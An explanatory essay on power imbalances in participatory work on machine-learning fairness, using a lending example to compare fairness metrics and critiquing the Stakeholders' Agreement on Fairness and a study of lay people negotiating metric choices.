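# Power imbalances among stakeholders in participatory machine-learning fairness, and what facilitators can do about them

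## Fairness, participation and power: the terms explained

Machine-learning systems help banks decide who gets a loan, courts estimate who will reoffend, and city offices select welfare applications for further review. Such a system learns from records of past cases to make predictions about new ones, and its mistakes can harm some groups more than others. In participatory work on fairness, organisers ask the people concerned to help decide what would make the system fair.

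A stakeholder is anyone who builds, pays for or uses a system, or whose life it affects. The affected group is the people the system helps make decisions about, such as loan applicants. The development team designs and builds the system and usually organises the discussion too. A facilitator plans and leads the discussion and should leave its outcome to others. Some discussions also include an independent adviser, an expert from outside the development team who advises the participants or the organisers. These people rarely meet as equals. A power imbalance is a difference in resources, knowledge, status or authority that lets some of them shape the outcome more than others, regardless of how good their reasons are.

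### Three metrics and a lender

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a system treats different groups or individuals. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) report more than 20 popular metrics in *EARN Fairness*, a study of how people without technical training choose among them. This section uses three, with the example of a lender that has two groups of applicants, A and B. Here, $Y=1$ means that an applicant would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the lender approves the applicant, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

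Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Equal opportunity ignores everyone who would default. Among the people who would repay, the lender must approve the same share in each group. The definition comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

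The outcome test looks only at people who got a loan, and compares how many of them repay:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

The economist Gary Becker proposed this test for lending. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches to show that this inference can be wrong. Suppose white drivers fall into two recognisable groups, with a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers into two groups with a 1% or a 50% chance. If an officer applies the same rule to everyone and searches any driver whose chance is above 10%, 75% of the searches of white drivers will find contraband, but only 50% of the searches of black drivers will.

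Suppose the lender has 100 applicants in each group, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Suppose first that the lender has a perfect predictor and approves exactly the people who would repay. Then suppose that it approves the 50 best applicants in each group instead.

| | Approved (A / B) | Share of repayers approved (A / B) | Share of loans repaid (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60 / 40 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
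| Best 50 in each group | 50 / 50 | 83% / 100% | 100% / 80% |

The perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity and the outcome test but violates demographic parity. Everyone who would repay gets a loan and the lender loses no money, but group B gets 20 fewer loans than group A.

Approving the best 50 instead satisfies parity but fails the other two metrics. Ten people in group A who would have repaid are refused loans, and the lender loses the profit it would have made on them. It also makes ten loans in group B that end in default, which hurts those borrowers too. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which a person's credit score rises if they repay a loan, falls if they default and stays the same if they are refused. In that model, 40 scores in group B rise under either policy, but under parity ten also fall. If a default takes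 away more than four times what a repayment adds, parity leaves the group's average score lower than if the lender had refused everyone in it. Liu and colleagues proved that equal approval rates can lower the average score of the group they are meant to protect, whereas, under a mild assumption, a lender that maximises profit cannot.

A fairer lending policy can also reduce the lender's losses in the long run. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied a lender that picks a policy using old data and then applies it to a population which that policy has already changed. They judged fairness by the position of the worse-off group. The fairer policy can reduce losses only if disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point lead to smaller losses afterwards when accepted than when refused. But if the lender counts its losses in prediction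 errors, they may fall because applicants become *less* creditworthy, so smaller losses are not evidence that borrowers are better off.

### Why the arithmetic does not settle it

Hardt and colleagues would reject parity because a lender can meet it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates, as in the top row of the table.

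The second objection takes the 60 and the 40 as given. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) disputes this, arguing that such base rates are partly a product of historical bias and biased measurement, and that a criterion that looks only at the model treats the distortion as a fixed fact. Suppose group B repays less often because earlier lenders charged it more. Then a system that approves 60 and 40 carries the earlier harm forward, and someone who sees it that way has a reason to want parity and to accept some defaults to get it. The two sides could agree on every figure for the 200 applicants and still disagree about how the figures came about and which harm is worse. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) reached the same point through theory, arguing that progress requires a stated view of how the world is and which harms one wants to prevent.

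One might hope to avoid the quarrel by meeting all three metrics at once. Bayes' rule ties them together within each group:

$$\text{share of loans repaid} = \frac{\text{share of repayers approved} \times \text{share who would repay}}{\text{share approved}}$$

If the lender approves the same share of each group, and the same share of those in each group who would repay, then the proportion of its loans that are repaid must be 1.5 times (60/40) as high in group A as in group B. The lender can satisfy any two of the metrics, but it can satisfy all three only if the groups repay at the same rate.

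A better-known conflict is between fairness conditions other than parity. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied systems that give each person a probability. They wanted a score of 70% to mean 70% in both groups. They also wanted people who turn out positive (those who do repay, say) to have the same average score in both groups, and the same for people who turn out negative. They proved that these conditions hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The dispute behind the theorem was over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest. Critics correctly showed that its errors fell differently on black and white defendants, and defenders correctly showed that its scores meant the same thing for both.

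Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners give this result too much weight, since hardly anyone needs two rates to be *exactly* equal. If the lender's imperfect model approves 60 people in group A, of whom 57 repay, and 40 in group B, of whom 38 repay, then equal opportunity holds, at 95% in each group, and so does the outcome test. But 7.5% of would-be defaulters in group A get a loan, compared with 3.3% in group B. Many people would accept that gap of about four points. With a cruder model, whose borrowers repay 48 loans out of 60 in group A and 32 out of 40 in group B, those shares become 30% and 13%, which is harder to accept.

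So for metrics based on errors, an accurate model can make the conflict small. Accuracy does not help with demographic parity, because both of these models approve 60 in one group and 40 in the other. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a metric depends on value judgements and requires real conversations with the people the system affects.

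A law or policy that demands "fairness" without naming a criterion therefore leaves open the main question of which criterion to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assigns that question to governance, where the people affected can contest the answer. A proposed process called the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness goes further and treats fairness itself as an agreement among the stakeholders. Under both approaches, what counts as fair depends heavily on how those discussions go.

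### Participation and its degrees

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. It goes back to Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), the aim there was workplace democracy, meaning more control for workers over wages and over who does which task. Researchers shared their knowledge of new technology with workers, which helped unions bargain over it. In the same period, large American companies took up participatory design to make better office products faster and at lower cost, whether or not the participants benefited.

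Methods that worked in a factory may not work for loan applicants, partly because a union supported the Scandinavian workers and loan applicants have no similar organization.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), about city planning in the United States, ranks participation on eight rungs according to how much power participants hold. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, which Arnstein classed as non-participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to "educate" them or engineer their support. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. People on these rungs may hear and speak, but they cannot make anyone heed them. Even at placation, where they can advise, the powerholders keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, in which citizens negotiate trade-offs with the powerholders.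 On the top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control, citizens hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies. She blamed racism, paternalism and resistance among the powerful, but also distrust, limited knowledge and weak organisation among the poor. Still, she called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many AI projects on the tokenistic rungs because they run a user survey or a single consultation and give nobody an enforceable right to influence anything.

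In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) sort participation by purpose into work, consultation and justice.

Participation as work covers people who label images for training data and anyone who has solved a reCAPTCHA, the picture puzzle websites use to check that a visitor is human. These people improve the system, often without knowing it and usually without pay. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for their consent and compensate them. Participation as consultation is a short project in which designers collect views at some stage and then continue on their own. It is useful only if it fits its particular setting. Participation as justice is a long partnership that tackles the causes of harm, for instance by giving people a means of redress. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company under commercial pressure can do it well.

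An afternoon workshop about lending is consultation, which is fine if everyone knows it. It becomes participation-washing when the lender uses the workshop to make a decision look legitimate even though participants had little influence on it. Birhane and colleagues also apply the term to projects that use participants' voices to serve aims someone had already set.

### How the stronger party prevails

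People can have "little influence" for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Suppose the lender invites six applicants from group B to choose a fairness metric with its credit manager and its data analyst.

The lender can win before the evening starts, by deciding what the evening is about. This is agenda power, control over which questions and options are open for discussion. The political theorist Steven Lukes gave it a central place in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Lukes argued that one cannot measure power just by watching who wins open disagreements, because a powerful party can also keep a grievance from ever coming up for decision. (Lukes added a deeper form, in which the powerful shape what others want, so that no grievance forms. The minutes of a meeting would hardly show that one.) In the workshop it might go like this:

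> The lender asks the six applicants to rank demographic parity, equal opportunity and the outcome test. One of them asks why group B pays higher interest, and the credit manager replies that another department handles pricing.

There is decent evidence that this is normal. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects. All 80 projects let stakeholders help shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, for example its features or decision thresholds, and eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. None gave them the power to stop, meaning to decide that nobody should build or use the system. The review may have missed such cases, though, because the researchers searched for AI projects and would have been unlikely to find one that its participants had called off.

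Choosing the metrics also sets an agenda. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the decision-maker's interests because they define bias as a departure from profit maximisation. This fits the outcome test well, but not demographic parity, which the profit-maximising lender in the example violates. Still, a list of metrics drawn up by the lender alone may leave out how the loans affect borrowers' lives, the question that matters most to them.

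A fair agenda is not much use to people who cannot check what they hear.

> The analyst reports that parity would lead to ten defaults in group B. Only the analyst knows that smaller loans would cut the number to three, and nobody thinks to ask.

This problem is serious in lending because a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In a real workshop, the 60 and the 40 would therefore be estimates, most likely the lender's own. The long-run effects raise the same problem. Whether the pessimistic result of Liu and colleagues or the hopeful one of Valdrighi and colleagues applies depends on how much repayments and defaults change people's scores, and the lender holds the records that would show this.

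Participants can also share relevant knowledge and not be believed. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. Her best-known example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that will not believe a black defendant.

An applicant who does seasonal work explains that people like her pay late in winter and catch up by spring, and the conversation moves on. After the break, the credit manager makes the same point, and the analyst writes it down.

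Fricker's term, testimonial injustice, applies only when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility. Even without prejudice, listeners may give an applicant less credibility than someone with a job title or a confident manner. The result for the applicant is much the same, so a facilitator has to watch for both.

Last, the lender can let the discussion run quite freely and then do as it likes. This is the simplest form of power in Lukes's account, where people want different things, someone has to decide, and one side gets its way.

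> After three evenings, all six applicants and the analyst agree on equal opportunity as the fairness criterion. The lender's board thanks them but keeps the approval threshold that earns the most profit.

This is exactly what Arnstein called placation. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that proper participation would include the ability to choose a product's direction, but was "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever change course. Better chairing of the meeting would not have changed the minds of the lender's board. *The urban right to AI* draws on planning research to argue for rights that participants can enforce after the meeting, such as a right to audit the system and conditions under which its operator must pause it.

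## The Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness: a proposed process

The Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness, or SAF, is a nine-stage procedure for building a machine-learning system with the people it will affect. Curto and Comim set it out in *SAF* (2023), an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. They were responding to the complaint that ethical guidelines name fairness as a principle but rarely explain how to apply it. In a 2019 survey they cite, 79% of technology workers said they would like practical help with ethical questions. Curto and Comim also wanted to challenge the imbalance of power over decisions about fairness.

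The Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness rests on the premise that no team will remove bias completely. People learn by generalising from experience, so everyone has some prejudice, and it gets into data, algorithms and developers' habits. A team can still manage bias openly and agree with other stakeholders on which imperfect result to accept.

### The nine stages

| Stage | What the development team does | What the other stakeholders do |
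|---|---|---|
| 0. Decide whether to build | Studies the setting and the likely harms, then identifies the stakeholders | Question the project's goals, agree on fairness objectives, and may conclude that the system is unnecessary |
| 1. Define needs | Documents users' needs and justifies how it ranks them | Describe their needs |
| 2. Start the project | Recruits a diverse team and lists the risks of bias | Reach agreements with the team |
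| 3. Frame the design | Studies real cases of exclusion | Join the design sessions |
| 4. Prepare data and train | Looks for blind spots and misleading proxies, and prefers good data to more data | No task, though people who supply data should get something of value |
| 5. Program the model | Adds methods that reduce bias | No task |
| 6. Test | Tests each known risk separately and looks for feedback effects | Users may comment on prototypes |
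| 7. Launch | Publishes indicators of the system's effects | Help to validate the launch |
| 8. Monitor | Repeats the process when the system changes and reports the bias that remains | Give feedback |

Most of the process's unusual features are in stage 0. Working alone at first, the team studies the legal, social and political setting and makes a preliminary assessment of how the system might affect people. It then looks for representatives of everyone with a legitimate stake, inside and outside the company, including groups exposed to discrimination. The team and these representatives ask whether the project serves aims they share. Curto and Comim want them to question corporate goals such as efficiency, accuracy and novelty. The stakeholders must also "feel empowered" to conclude that the system is unnecessary, in which case the team should not build it.

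None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed gave participants that choice. The timing is also good, because a project is easy to drop before anyone has written code, whereas a year later the developer has staff, contracts and a prototype to defend.

But stakeholders who feel empowered to say no may still be unable to enforce their refusal, and Curto and Comim name nobody who could make a company respect it. Birhane and colleagues describe a case where people could enforce a refusal. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition, and then kept the recordings from outside companies, which therefore could not train models on them. The loan applicants from the previous section have nothing similar to withhold, because the lender already owns the repayment records.

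The process can also deadlock. The company is a stakeholder, so if an agreement needs everybody, the stakeholders can't conclude that the system is unnecessary without the company's consent. Suppose the six applicants say no to the system and the credit manager says yes. If the lender then builds nothing, every stakeholder has a veto, but if it carries on, only the lender has one. Curto and Comim give no rule for this case, although such a rule would determine who can stop the system.

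After stage 0 the stakeholders' role shrinks. They help with the design at stage 3, have no task at stages 4 and 5, and mostly give feedback from then on. Technical choices in the middle stages can therefore undo what people agreed at the start. For example, the seasonal worker's winter payments come late, so whether the data show her as having repaid or defaulted depends on how many days late the analyst counts as a default. The analyst decides this at stage 4, when she has no task in the process.

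### What the process does about power

Curto and Comim list power imbalance among the risks of their own process. In *SAF* they accept that powerful stakeholders may undervalue what vulnerable groups say, and that participation can then make matters worse. They offer three measures:

- The development team must discuss how to deal with power imbalances *before* it invites anyone.
- "If necessary", the team looks for expert advice, so that participants feel free and empowered to express their opinions.
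- The team accompanies the stakeholders through the process, towards agreements that all of them can accept.

They add that tension is bound to arise. They do not discuss who should chair the meetings, whether participants get paid, or what the expert should know.

The advice measure comes from *Participatory AI futures* (2021), an essay by Helena Hollis and Jess Whittlestone that draws lessons for AI from research on climate change. Curto and Comim rely on it for three recommendations. Organisers should balance technical expertise against a diversity of perspectives and manage power imbalances in the group. They should agree on the social benefits they want and check at the end whether the project delivered them. They should also bring in expert help where participants might not otherwise feel free to speak.

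The first recommendation is difficult because each specialist the organisers invite makes the other participants feel less expert, so the facilitator has more to do as the discussion becomes better informed. The setting also differs, because a lender has a product waiting for approval, while people discussing the future of the climate or of AI in general seldom do. Help that gets shy people talking may not be enough when one side stands to gain or lose money from the outcome.

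### The argument for agreement

Step by step, the case for the process runs like this:

1. Fairness has no single meaning that fits every system.
2. So the people with a stake in a system should agree on what fairness means for it.
3. Their agreement counts only if all of them could speak freely.
4. Preparation, facilitation and expert advice can secure that freedom.

The claim that fairness has no single meaning is the easiest to defend, because the three metrics in the lending example conflict and philosophers disagree too. *Fairness* (2023), the preprint of the paper, gives the example of recruitment software. A follower of John Rawls's theory of justice might have it favour applicants from poorer areas, while someone concerned with recognising identities might have it favour groups that have suffered discrimination.

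A parliament, a court or a regulator could decide what fairness means instead of the stakeholders. Birhane and colleagues think such a body must decide matters of major public concern, such as the coercive enforcement of law, because a gathering convened by a private company cannot replace democratic politics. Curto and Comim accept part of this argument. In their process, stakeholders may question the law, and may even prompt a change in it, but cannot agree to break it.

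The step from "no single meaning" to "let them agree" relies on an idea from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (English translation 1990), Habermas defends discourse ethics, according to which a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in a practical discussion. Anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim, introduce a new one, or express wishes and needs. Nobody may use pressure to prevent this, and participants should be swayed only by the better argument.

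Habermas argued that anybody who sincerely tries to convince others already relies on these rules, so they are not simply values that a person might decline. For example, a lender would be misusing the word "convinced" if they announced that everyone was convinced after the people from group B had left the room. Curto and Comim take from Habermas the belief that people with different values can still reason together, and can therefore reach agreements about a particular system.

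An actual agreement can fall well short of this standard, because the SAF records what some representatives did accept, while Habermas asks what everyone *could* accept in a discussion without pressure. He also distinguishes consensus, where people are persuaded by the same reasons, from compromise, where each side settles for what it can get. He considers a compromise fair only if the parties bargain from roughly balanced positions. Curto and Comim require agreements to be "acceptable", and a compromise can meet that requirement.

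Suppose the lender now approves 40 people in group B and will continue to do so if the talks fail. It offers 42. The applicants think 50 would be fair, but they accept 42 because the alternative is 40. Everyone has spoken freely and agreed, but the number came from what would have happened without an agreement, and even a very skilful facilitator would not have changed it much.

### Fraser and Young against Habermas

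Even when stakeholders try to persuade each other, their social positions affect the discussion. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made this objection in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), which examines Habermas's history of the salons and coffee houses of eighteenth-century Europe, where men of different rank talked as if they were equals. Fraser argued that people cannot set status aside just by agreeing to. Even after formal barriers are removed, some speakers still interrupt more, and others have their points ignored. Pretending to be equals generally helps the dominant group, because it makes the inequality awkward to mention.

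Fraser wanted participants to discuss the inequality openly. She also valued separate forums, where a subordinate group can work out what it thinks and how to say it before facing everyone else. She thought equal participation ultimately requires a more equal society, which no facilitator can create.

The SAF holds up against this criticism better than one might expect, because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that the stakeholders are equals. The team must discuss power, but it does so among its own members, before the applicants arrive. Fraser's point was that the people with less power should be able to raise the subject themselves. An organiser could fix this by giving the applicants an evening to meet on their own, then opening the first joint meeting with a discussion of power.

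A defender of Habermas can reply that if the credit manager wins a discussion because of rank, the fault is presumably that rank decided the outcome instead of reasons, which is a fault by Habermas's own standard. Fraser's objection therefore weakens the claim that organisers can make everyone free to speak, but not the claim that an agreement counts only if everyone could speak freely. The defender can still say that some meetings are freer than others, and that a lender who listens under imperfect conditions is better than one who never asks. That seems right, but it makes an agreement only some evidence that a metric is fair. The strength of that evidence depends on how the talks went, which outsiders cannot tell from the signatures.

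Curto and Comim approvingly quote the American political theorist Iris Marion Young's remark that "rational reflection on justice begins in a hearing", but they do not address her later essay *Communication and the Other* (1996), which raises a problem for their proposal. Young argued there that the norms of deliberation favour people with the right education, because calm, general and well-ordered speech is treated as more reasonable than angry, halting or personal speech. An applicant who raises her voice about what a refusal did to her family may know more about the harm than anyone else present, but be remembered for losing her temper.

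Young proposed making room for three other kinds of communication. Greeting means acknowledging the others before the argument starts. Rhetoric includes humour and emotion. Storytelling can show people what a situation is like for someone who lives in it.

Seyla Benhabib, another political philosopher, replied in the same year that public institutions cannot rely on these forms. She argued that a rule for strangers needs reasons they can examine, and that a greeting or a moving story may sway a meeting arbitrarily. The lender's credit manager might also tell a story, about a family that lost its home over a loan it should never have received, and that could quickly lead the group to reject demographic parity, whatever the numbers were.

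Young meant her three forms to supplement argument, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A facilitator can let the seasonal worker tell her story and then ask the analyst to count how many borrowers pay late in winter and have caught up by May. The SAF allows for this at stage 3, where the team should pay special attention to personal experiences. But the stakeholders agree on their fairness objectives at stage 0, so the stories may come too late to inform that decision.

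### A party that also runs the talks

Both objections assume that the organiser wants the weaker side to be heard. In the SAF, the organiser is the development team, whose employer has a stake in the outcome. The team writes the impact assessment that guides the consultation, chooses which stakeholders are legitimate, and ranks users' preferences. When the other stakeholders have too much information to gather and weigh, the team also helps them focus. The three measures against power imbalance may well make an applicant more confident about speaking, but the developer still controls the agenda, most of the information and the final product.

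Curto and Comim justify this arrangement by arguing that a company is responsible for the values built into its technology and must therefore also find the people its technology affects. If outsiders ran the process, the company could treat fairness as somebody else's job. The team also knows the system best and has a budget. These are reasons to make the company pay and take part, but they are no particular reason to let it run the meetings.

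The organiser does not have to control the agenda. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a volunteer community of more than 400 people that works on machine translation for African languages. Its members published their meeting agendas and voted on them.

*Come to us first* (2024) gives some idea of what tends to happen when developers set the direction. The study draws on 16 interviews with members of community organisations that had worked with AI teams. It reports that these members contributed many ideas and much labour, but their goals often gave way to those of other stakeholders, including the AI teams. Funders' agendas had a pervasive influence. Many members expected a tool they could use, but only two of the 14 projects produced one. The interviews give only the community organisations' side, but these were partnerships for social good, where one would expect developers to be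 most accommodating.

The words "if necessary" make the problem worse, because the development team alone judges whether it needs advice about power. People rarely notice their own advantages. A team that has intimidated the other participants will see a polite meeting with few objections and may conclude that all is well, so the teams that most need advice are among the least likely to ask for it. Curto and Comim could fix this by including an adviser by default, unless the affected group decides it does not want one.

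### Advice for whom?

Such an adviser might help the organisers run the discussion, advising them on whom to invite, how to arrange the room, and when to split into smaller groups. Curto and Comim have this role in mind. The adviser could instead work for the affected group, reading the lender's figures on its behalf and telling it which questions to ask.

The analyst in the earlier example kept quiet about smaller loans, which would have prevented most of the defaults. An expert on meetings could have made sure all six applicants spoke, but they would still have relied on the wrong number. A credit expert working for the applicants would probably have asked about loan sizes. Many campaigning groups have no such expert. Respondents told CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, that they lacked the technical knowledge to analyse AI systems. One described a shortage of experts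 in Nigeria who could audit systems for bias, and said that without them "we cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers".

The Scandinavian researchers who helped trade unions in the 1970s did this second job. In 1986 the US Congress created a more formal version, technical assistance grants for communities near the most seriously polluted sites. A residents' group can apply for an initial grant of up to $50,000 to hire an adviser of its choice. The adviser explains the government's studies and clean-up plans and helps residents comment on them. Groups set up or supported by a polluter cannot apply.

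The grants also show the limits of such help. Residents normally have to cover a fifth of the project's cost, in money or in work. They cannot spend the grant on drilling wells or collecting new samples, so their adviser depends largely on data that others gathered. An adviser to loan applicants would be in the same position without a right to see the lender's records. The Environmental Protection Agency still chooses the clean-up plan, and community acceptance is one of the nine criteria it considers.

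A Canadian public inquiry in the 1970s went further. It was led by the judge Thomas Berger and examined a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. Indigenous and environmental groups received public money to prepare their own evidence, and Berger also travelled to hear residents in their own communities. His 1977 report recommended that the government postpone the pipeline for ten years and allow no pipeline across the northern Yukon. It is unclear how much the funded experts contributed to that result. But the groups presented their evidence to a judge who did not work for the pipeline companies, and the SAF does not include a comparable independent person.

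Facilitators and advisers can each be more or less independent. The hope of another contract may influence a facilitator whom the lender pays, and an adviser whom the applicants choose can start to speak in their place. One case that involved an outside adviser was Amsterdam's plan to check welfare applications with an algorithm, which a council representing welfare clients opposed.

### Participation-washing and the minimum standard

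A lender with no intention of changing anything could complete all nine stages and advertise the result. Sloane, Moss and colleagues gave the best-known warning about this risk. In response, Curto and Comim ask the stakeholders to agree on objectives for managing bias and for the participation itself. The team publishes these objectives, assesses them at intervals, and surveys the participants' satisfaction. Participation counts as effective only if both the project meets its objectives on bias and the stakeholders judge the participation positively.

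Publishing the objectives is the strongest part of this reply, because a journalist or campaign group can compare what the lender promised in March with what it did by December. The satisfaction survey is weaker, because people can enjoy three well-run evenings that change nothing, particularly if they expected little. The survey also leaves out people who were never invited, who Birhane and colleagues note are typically the worst-off. The development team would apparently run the survey too, and the only consequence of a bad result is that the company should stop calling its participation effective.

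Sloane and colleagues suggest a different kind of check, a database of failed participation projects from many sectors, which would help outsiders recognise a pattern. A company has little reason to report its own failures, though, so someone else would have to keep the database.

Curto and Comim recognise that even sincere participation can end in discrimination, so they require the outcome to satisfy, at a minimum, demographic parity and "negative dominance". Their example of negative dominance is that black applicants should not make up the majority of the people an employer rejects.

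This standard fits badly with the rest of the process. The argument began from the claim that fairness has no single meaning, and the preprint lists demographic parity among the "mechanical" interpretations of fairness that Young criticised. In the lending example, the perfect predictor gives group B 60 of the 100 refusals, so the lender fails both conditions. The lender would pass by approving the best 50 applicants in each group. If the six applicants and the analyst had agreed on equal opportunity and accepted the perfect predictor's result, perhaps to spare group B the extra defaults, the minimum standard would have overridden their agreement.

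The two conditions also interact oddly. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of applicants and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the shares the lender refuses. Then

$$\text{group B's share of refusals} = \frac{n_B\, r_B}{n_A\, r_A + n_B\, r_B}$$

Demographic parity makes $r_A$ and $r_B$ equal, so they cancel, and group B's share of the refusals equals its share of the applicants. If 30 of 100 applicants belong to group B, it gets 30% of the refusals, so a lender that meets parity also meets negative dominance. If 70 do, it gets 70%, and the lender can meet both conditions only by refusing nobody. Without parity, negative dominance protects a minority only weakly. A lender could refuse all 30 people in group B and 35 of the 70 in group A, and group B would still make up only 46% of the refusals.

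Some minimum standard still makes sense. Minimum-wage laws limit what workers can agree to because some would otherwise accept too little, and the applicants who settled for 42 approvals were in a similar position. But the weaker side should probably be able to waive a standard meant to protect it, after independent advice, when it has good reasons to prefer something else.

### Has anyone tried it?

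Curto and Comim wrote in 2023 that the process had not yet been empirically validated. They recommended that a company start with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify, and that a multidisciplinary ethics board review the process.

No trial seems to have appeared in print since. In March 2026 the citation database Scopus listed three citations of Curto and Comim's article, which suggests that few researchers have taken it up. A company could have used the process without publishing anything, but it is not obvious why a company would use it. Curto and Comim admit that firms may see the SAF as an overhead, and answer that employees and users increasingly press for fairer systems. In support, they report that 63% of technology workers want more time and resources to think about the impact of their work, but this is weak evidence of what their employers want.

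Others have developed similar ideas separately. Between 2022 and 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) built a framework with SocietyInside and more than 300 individuals and groups, and presents it in *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle*. The framework, which ECNL has piloted, requires a purpose that goes beyond the developer's interests, a fair process that starts early enough to influence decisions, and a visible effect on the result. In July 2025 the researcher Marta Gibin gave a talk, *Altering Power Relations in Defining AI Fairness*, about a negotiation process from the Mammoth project. She criticised the dominance of computer science in debates about fairness. Both projects address power, as the SAF does, but neither tested the SAF's three measures.

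A proper test would compare several groups working on the same lending decision, some with their own adviser and some with only the development team to help them. Researchers could then check whether the advised groups found the missing fact about smaller loans, and whether the lender changed its approval rule as a result. Asking participants whether they felt empowered would not be enough.

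## Choosing a fairness metric together: two studies

Curto and Comim ask stakeholders to agree on what fairness means, but do not describe how people who disagree would reach agreement. In EARN Fairness, Luo and colleagues observed people trying to do this. They put 18 people with no background in AI in the position of credit applicants and asked them, first alone and then in teams, which fairness metric a credit-rating model should meet.

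EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Each participant spent an hour alone with a researcher, who explained the metrics with an interactive tool. The researcher then asked the participant to rank their three favourites, give their reasons, and say how much unfairness they would tolerate. In a second one-hour session, teams reviewed the definitions together and negotiated a choice that every member had to approve. The researchers stayed out of the negotiations.

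The tool runs on the German Credit Dataset, 1,000 records that researchers often use to study fairness. It shows each applicant's details next to an expert's credit rating and the model's prediction, which was right 76% of the time. The tool compares women with men, people under 25 with everyone older, foreign workers with others, and combinations of these groups. For each metric, users see the gap between groups as a bar, and can open the individual cases behind it or change a rating to see how the gap changes. Eight participants found the tool mentally demanding, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting".

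| Metric | What it asks of the lender | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of each group's repayers | 1 |
| Predictive equality | Approve the same share of each group's defaulters | 0 |
| Equalized odds | Meet both equal opportunity and predictive equality | 1 |
| Outcome test | Have the same share of loans repaid in each group | 0 |
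| Conditional statistical parity | Approve the same share of each group among people with, say, the same type of job | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Decide the same way if only the applicant's age, gender or foreign-worker status were different | 6 |
| Consistency | Treat similar applicants alike | 5 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people could not choose between counterfactual fairness and consistency. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the metric researchers use most. People who preferred the individual metrics said group averages hide differences between people. Those who preferred conditional statistical parity often said that jobs and savings predict repayment, so a fair comparison should take them into account.

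One participant, P17, objected that age affects a person's employment and credit history, so comparing only people with the same history isn't fair. In the lending example, suppose 80 of the 100 applicants in group A have savings, but only 40 of the 100 in group B do. The lender approves 70% of savers and 20% of non-savers, whatever their group. Conditional statistical parity holds, but the lender approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. If group B has fewer savers because earlier employers underpaid its members, the metric still treats their lack of savings as a legitimate reason for refusing them.

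### Three negotiations

Luo and colleagues deliberately spread people with similar preferences across the teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate about.

Team 1 narrowed the list of metrics by voting. It chose groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as young women, over groups defined by one, dropped the three least popular metrics, and then kept only the favourites. Three people supported conditional statistical parity and three supported counterfactual fairness, so they had to argue. One member complained that group metrics could favour a woman over a man with the same income. Another thought that considering only individuals was selfish. They agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and use counterfactual fairness for a second review when an applicant complains.

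In Team 2, each member presented three favourites and defended them, but nobody changed their mind. A vote on the team's top three failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. P17 then suggested conditional statistical parity for groups, followed by a metric for individuals. Everyone but P15 wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric. P15 wanted consistency as well, so the team took both.

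Team 3 had five members because one did not turn up, and some of them dominated the debate. P10 led the argument for counterfactual fairness and P18 the argument for conditional statistical parity. P10's side had three of the five members, and the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second. Age and education do not explain who led, since P18 was the youngest person there and neither of the two members with master's degrees took the lead. Luo and colleagues do not report speaking times, so it is hard to know whether the quieter members agreed or had just stopped trying.

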